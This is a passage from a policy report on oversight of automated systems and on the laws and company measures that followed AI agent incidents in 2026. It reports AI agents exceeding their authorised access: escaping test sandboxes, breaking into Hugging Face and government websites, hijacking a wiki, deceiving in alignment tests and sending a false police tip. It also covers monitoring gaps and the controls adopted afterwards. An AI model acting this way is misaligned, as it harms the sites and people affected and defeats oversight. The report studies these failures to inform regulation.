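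*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. However, these experiments measured average accuracy, and a person who makes routine decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

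The design of a review task also affects how many AI errors people catch. Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged instead of only pointing them out. An official who must fill in a form to overrule a computer, but can agree with one click, has the same incentive to accept its suggestions. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

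In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed software look acceptable. A government can defend a doubtful program by pointing to the official who signs off its results. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

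The person in the loop may also take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The blame had some basis, since the driver had been distracted, but Uber had chosen to remove other safeguards.

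Oversight can work when people have time, relevant knowledge and a practical way to intervene. The off-duty pilot on the Lion Air flight was not struggling with the controls and could think about the cause. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to sort breast scans by risk, while radiologists still made the decisions. One radiologist read each lower-risk scan and two read each high-risk one. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and did 44% less reading.

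Institutions can also test whether oversight works by planting errors, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. A benefits agency could mix accusations it knows are false into the cases its officials review. If the officials approved most of them, the agency would know that their review did little to stop false accusations.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

A restriction can do harm if it delays a technology that saves lives. In *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND built a model to estimate this harm for driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The model covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars would arrive, how fast people would adopt them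 and how quickly they would improve.

Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in nearly every scenario over the short term and in all of them over the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

Most of the benefit of releasing driverless cars early comes from having much safer cars in wide use sooner. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and driverless cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of all driving. They would save about 400 lives a year. If they later did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would save 28,800 a year. Bringing that later stage forward by five years would save 144,000 lives. The large totals therefore depend on the assumption that releasing cars early makes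 them improve and spread sooner.

Later events support part of this reasoning. Waymo's cars improved while driving on public roads, and a rule that kept them off until they were nearly perfect would have led to more injuries. But Waymo did not need a lenient standard for long. It reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would pass the 75% test for injuries, though there isn't yet enough evidence to show that they would pass it for deaths.

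Driverless cars have also spread slowly without any national rule that they must first be much safer than people. Waymo had driven 270 million miles by June 2026, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Strict safety standards cannot explain most of that delay. Money and technical difficulty explain some of it, and so does lost trust. Cruise's permits were suspended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the taxi service. If an early release leads to a scandal that sets the technology back five years, the arithmetic above becomes a reason to wait.

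A 10% standard would also be almost impossible to check in advance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 20% improvement in the death rate takes about 11 billion miles of driving. Detecting a 10% improvement would take roughly four times as many. A regulator would have to rely on injury data, simulations and the company's own evidence. RAND's model is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a particular company's cars have reached even the 10% standard.

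### What distinguished the restrictions that worked

The limits that worked best took effect before anyone understood the problem. The five-second trading pause in Chicago did not require anyone to know why prices were falling, and the redesigned MCAS shuts off when its sensors disagree, whether or not the pilots have noticed. By contrast, the reminder to 737 pilots and the rule requiring Knight to have controls both relied on unprepared people to take the decisive step.

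Effective limits also covered failures other than the most recent one. In October 2011, Knight accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether other software could send out mistaken orders. Ten months later, a different fault cost it about 60 times as much. Each failure had a specific, fixable cause, as opponents of broad restrictions would expect. But fixing the first did not prevent the second, whereas a firm-wide limit on orders would have contained both.

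Someone outside the company also needs to check that it follows the rules. Knight Capital judged its own compliance, and the FAA had left much of the Boeing 737 MAX's original approval to Boeing's employees. Before the MAX could return to service, the FAA tested the changes itself, and European regulators did their own review instead of accepting the American one.

The price bands improved because regulators ran them as a six-year trial. During the trial, the exchanges had to supply data, and they corrected faults such as those of August 2015. China's circuit breaker covered the whole market from its first day, and the government found the flaw in the breaker only when the market closed.

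These are a few well-documented cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions. But exchanges record every trade and aviation authorities count flights, so they can at least see whether failures become less frequent after a rule changes. Without similar records of how many tasks AI agents carry out and how often they exceed their permissions, regulators could keep a useless limit for years or drop one that works.

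## Which restrictions have followed AI failures, and do they address the causes?

Few of the AI laws in force in December 2026 were responses to that year's failures. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed their laws on the most advanced models in 2025. The quickest changes after the break-ins of summer 2026 came from the companies, which paused training and tightened the limits on their agents. The companies could legally drop most of those limits.

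| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU incident reports for the most powerful models | In force, with fines possible since August |
| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | In force since 2 December |
| EU human oversight rules | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Start in January 2027 |
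| US government access to models before release | Voluntary |
| Federal audits, shutdown orders or a ban on superintelligence | Bills in Congress |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No agreement to negotiate one |

### Europe's postponed oversight rules

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits or a job. The provider must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, overrule its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The rules depend on those people noticing the system's mistakes, which they often fail to do.

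Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. They also softened a duty to train staff, so organisations now have to take steps to support their employees' understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

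Under the EU AI Act, a benefits agency that already uses a high-risk system when the rules start has until August 2030 to comply, so people it accuses of fraud may have to wait until then for protection. An agency with a program like Robodebt might never have to comply, because the Act covers software that "infers" how to produce its output, and Robodebt only divided a person's annual income by 26. The Act also exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover a European counterpart of Maven that only armed forces used.

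Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has also banned the sale in the EU of AI systems meant to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Legislators acted because people were already using AI this way on a large scale. The ban clearly followed recorded harm, but that harm came from misuse, not from systems acting on their own.

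### Reporting incidents in Europe

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system must report serious incidents, investigate them, and tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could obscure the cause. The article's official starting date was 2 August 2026, and the new regulation did not change it. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives later dates of December 2027 and August 2028, probably because the rules defining a high-risk system have not started yet, so the article does not yet apply to any system.

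Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the Act as requiring them to do so "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed a code of practice that allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

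These deadlines do not clearly cover every incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had found out. The company filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it had arrived. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied. OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, the "RubyGems" incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

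The Act may not apply to the Hugging Face break-in because it exempts research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market. The prototype behind most of the attack was never for sale, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore argue the Act does not cover such tests. OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a small part in the attack, if it had already released that model in Europe.

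The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It had not announced any penalty.

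Enforcement also depends on staff. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people when the AI Office gained its new powers in August. In November, campaigners complained to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. In the German case, neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed the agents before outsiders did.

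### State laws in America

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

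The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' break-ins "a warning shot to us all". But California's SB 53, the only one of the sponsors' three laws in force that summer, may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. Its rule on models that deceive their developers has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test qualifies.

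Shorter reporting deadlines make little difference when a company is slow to notice an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and any mandatory reporting period would have begun only then. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by only 12 days compared with a 15-day one.

Audits could help more, because an auditor doesn't have to wait for an accident. An auditor who asked OpenAI in June which hacking tests it was monitoring could have found that the monitors for ExploitGym were off. The auditor would have needed access to internal tests of unreleased models, because comparing the company's public products with its published framework would not have revealed the problem.

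### Federal control over releases

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

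The Commerce Department cannot have been responding to the break-ins by Claude models, because even Anthropic had not yet discovered them. The government seems to have acted because of the models' capabilities rather than any past incident. Its order to Anthropic shows that officials can take a model off the market quickly without a new law. But outsiders cannot judge whether officials use this power well. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

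Limits on when a model can be released and who can use it are expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a company expects to earn $1.2 billion from a model over six months, a six-week delay could cost it around $300 million. Ball adds that nobody will build $100 billion data centres to serve only the customers the government permits.

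Criminal law may not fill the gaps. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime when someone does it "knowingly", and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A person who ran the same attack by hand could face prosecution, while a company whose agents did it might not.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

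Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. A clear majority initially supported a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted it within a year.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block any proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the last two days as the majority tried to win over Russia and the United States:

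1. Supporters proposed to negotiate a binding protocol.
2. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to these words.
4. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

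The final agreement is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but it does not specify what the instrument should contain. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

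Løvold concludes that governments wanting a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines set a precedent by negotiating it outside the convention. More than 160 countries have joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China have not. A weapons treaty made the same way might leave out the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons. It would also not apply to a system like Maven unless it covered software that proposes targets to people.

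### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitors to read a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. It has also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and is training models to stop or ask for help when a task turns out to be impossible.

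One new rule addresses the mistake OpenAI's staff made on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Knowing which test caused it would no longer be enough to let the test continue. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas managers before the *Challenger* disaster put it on those who wanted to stop. It would have helped in June only if OpenAI had classed that alert as one of the most severe.

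In September OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived more and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI based this restriction on measured behaviour and imposed it before any customer could use the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

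Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks agents' attempts to escape their test environment, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. It disclosed in October that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). It then suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

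That suspension directly addresses the configuration mistakes behind the earlier break-ins. But it also makes the tests less realistic, and Anthropic's newer models can recognise a simulation. The company may eventually have to reconnect some tests to find out how the models behave online.

These measures came within days or months, while the EU's oversight rules will take effect more than three years after the AI Act passed. The measures also target known causes more precisely than any of the laws do. But they bind only the company that adopts them, for as long as it chooses. A competitor that kept its largest training run going while OpenAI's was on hold would have gained time.

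### The call for a slower pace

Employees of the leading AI companies made this competitive problem public on 28 July 2026 in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to build better ones. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all the signatories work at companies that build advanced models, and that they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

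The letter asks for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei went further, arguing in an essay that the pace of development needed to slow. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would welcome safety requirements for developers of advanced AI.

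Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. Suppose there are two companies, and each scores its possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores one point more by racing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by slowing down. A two-point penalty for racing would change this. If the rival slowed down, the company would score 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival raced, it would score 0 by racing and 1 by slowing down. But the penalty works only if someone can detect a company that races in secret, so an agreement would need reliable ways to check what each company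 is doing.

A critic can reply that the letter suits its signatories, because their employers are ahead and a rule that slowed everyone would help them stay there. A start-up a year behind would find it harder to catch up if it needed permission for each large training run. The letter also requires nothing of the signatories' employers until somebody builds the tools and decides to use them. A frightening account of what a model did also advertises its abilities, and Hutchins complained that OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in was mainly publicity.

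Anthropic's other proposals give this suspicion some support. Willison notes that, days before the letter, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's products as well as the public. But delays would also cost the companies money, as Ball's argument shows, and OpenAI had already accepted a delay when it paused its training.

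A company's self-interest is a reason to examine its proposal closely, but it cannot show that the proposal is wrong. One useful check is whether the rule would constrain the companies asking for it at least as much as their smaller rivals. A cap on the largest training runs would pass this check, since only the leading companies can afford such runs. A fixed licence fee of $50 million would hardly affect a company with $50 billion in revenue but could ruin a start-up, so it would fail.

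### Do the measures match the causes?

Five causes recur in the cases from Michigan, Australia, Minab and the AI companies. The table lists each cause with a measure that would address it.

| Cause | Measure | Does a law require it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing monitoring | Watch every risky test live | Not explicitly | Companies choose their own methods |
| Excessive access | Block what the task does not need | Not explicitly | Companies can restore access |
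| Late disclosure | Report by a fixed deadline | Yes, for some incidents | Harmless or unnoticed cases |
| Unclear authority | Name someone who must stop the system | In the EU from December 2027 | Internal tests and military use |
| No appeal | Review by a person before any penalty | Partly, in the EU | Older systems and simple formulas |

The law is most developed on disclosure, but existing duties mostly require reports to governments, and victims may need the information sooner. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. A duty to warn affected outsiders would have helped the police, as well as the companies that did not know Claude models had broken into them.

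The main failures in the 2026 break-ins were in monitoring and access, and the laws leave both largely to the companies. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the states require published safety frameworks. A company could satisfy the state rules with a framework that does not mention monitoring its hacking tests. Legislators could instead require companies to monitor any agent running with its safety filters off and block its access to the open internet. That rule would have applied to all the major hacking tests that went wrong that summer. It would not have guaranteed that agents stayed offline, since OpenAI's agents got online through a flaw nobody knew about, but live monitoring might have caught them.

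Appeals received little attention in 2026, despite the experience of Michigan and Australia. EU data protection law, in force since 2018, restricts important decisions made by a computer alone and often lets people contest them. It is usefully broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers any automated processing, including simple arithmetic such as dividing by 26. But an agency can avoid much of this protection if an official genuinely reviews each case, even if the official usually agrees with the computer.

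### Failures, capability or company size

Some restrictions respond to a recorded failure. California closed its freeways to Waymo after the company's cars drove into closed construction zones, and Anthropic cut its tests off from the internet after its agents misused their access. Marcus's proposed recall of agents would also respond to past failures. These limits closely fit the known danger, but they come after the first people have been harmed, and they may miss related dangers. A British parliamentary committee has called for an independent AI regulator, mainly because of deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, and a regulator designed around those harms might know little about agents.

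Other rules depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's monitoring requirement uses an existing model as its point of comparison, and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic seems to have had a similar basis. Such rules can prevent a first failure, but capability is hard to measure, so legislators often use the amount of training computation instead. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Suppose a model with dangerous hacking skills takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a developer then learns to produce an equally skilled model with a twentieth of that, or 10²⁵. The new model would be far below California's threshold and no longer above the EU's.

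New York's law also depends on revenue, as do the strictest duties in California's. That spares small companies paperwork and covers the developers with the most powerful models, but revenue does not reliably identify who caused a failure. Irregular, the contractor whose configuration mistake gave agents internet access in five of the break-ins, builds tests and does not train frontier models. The British institute whose agents pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code is part of a government. None of the three state laws would have applied to either organization.
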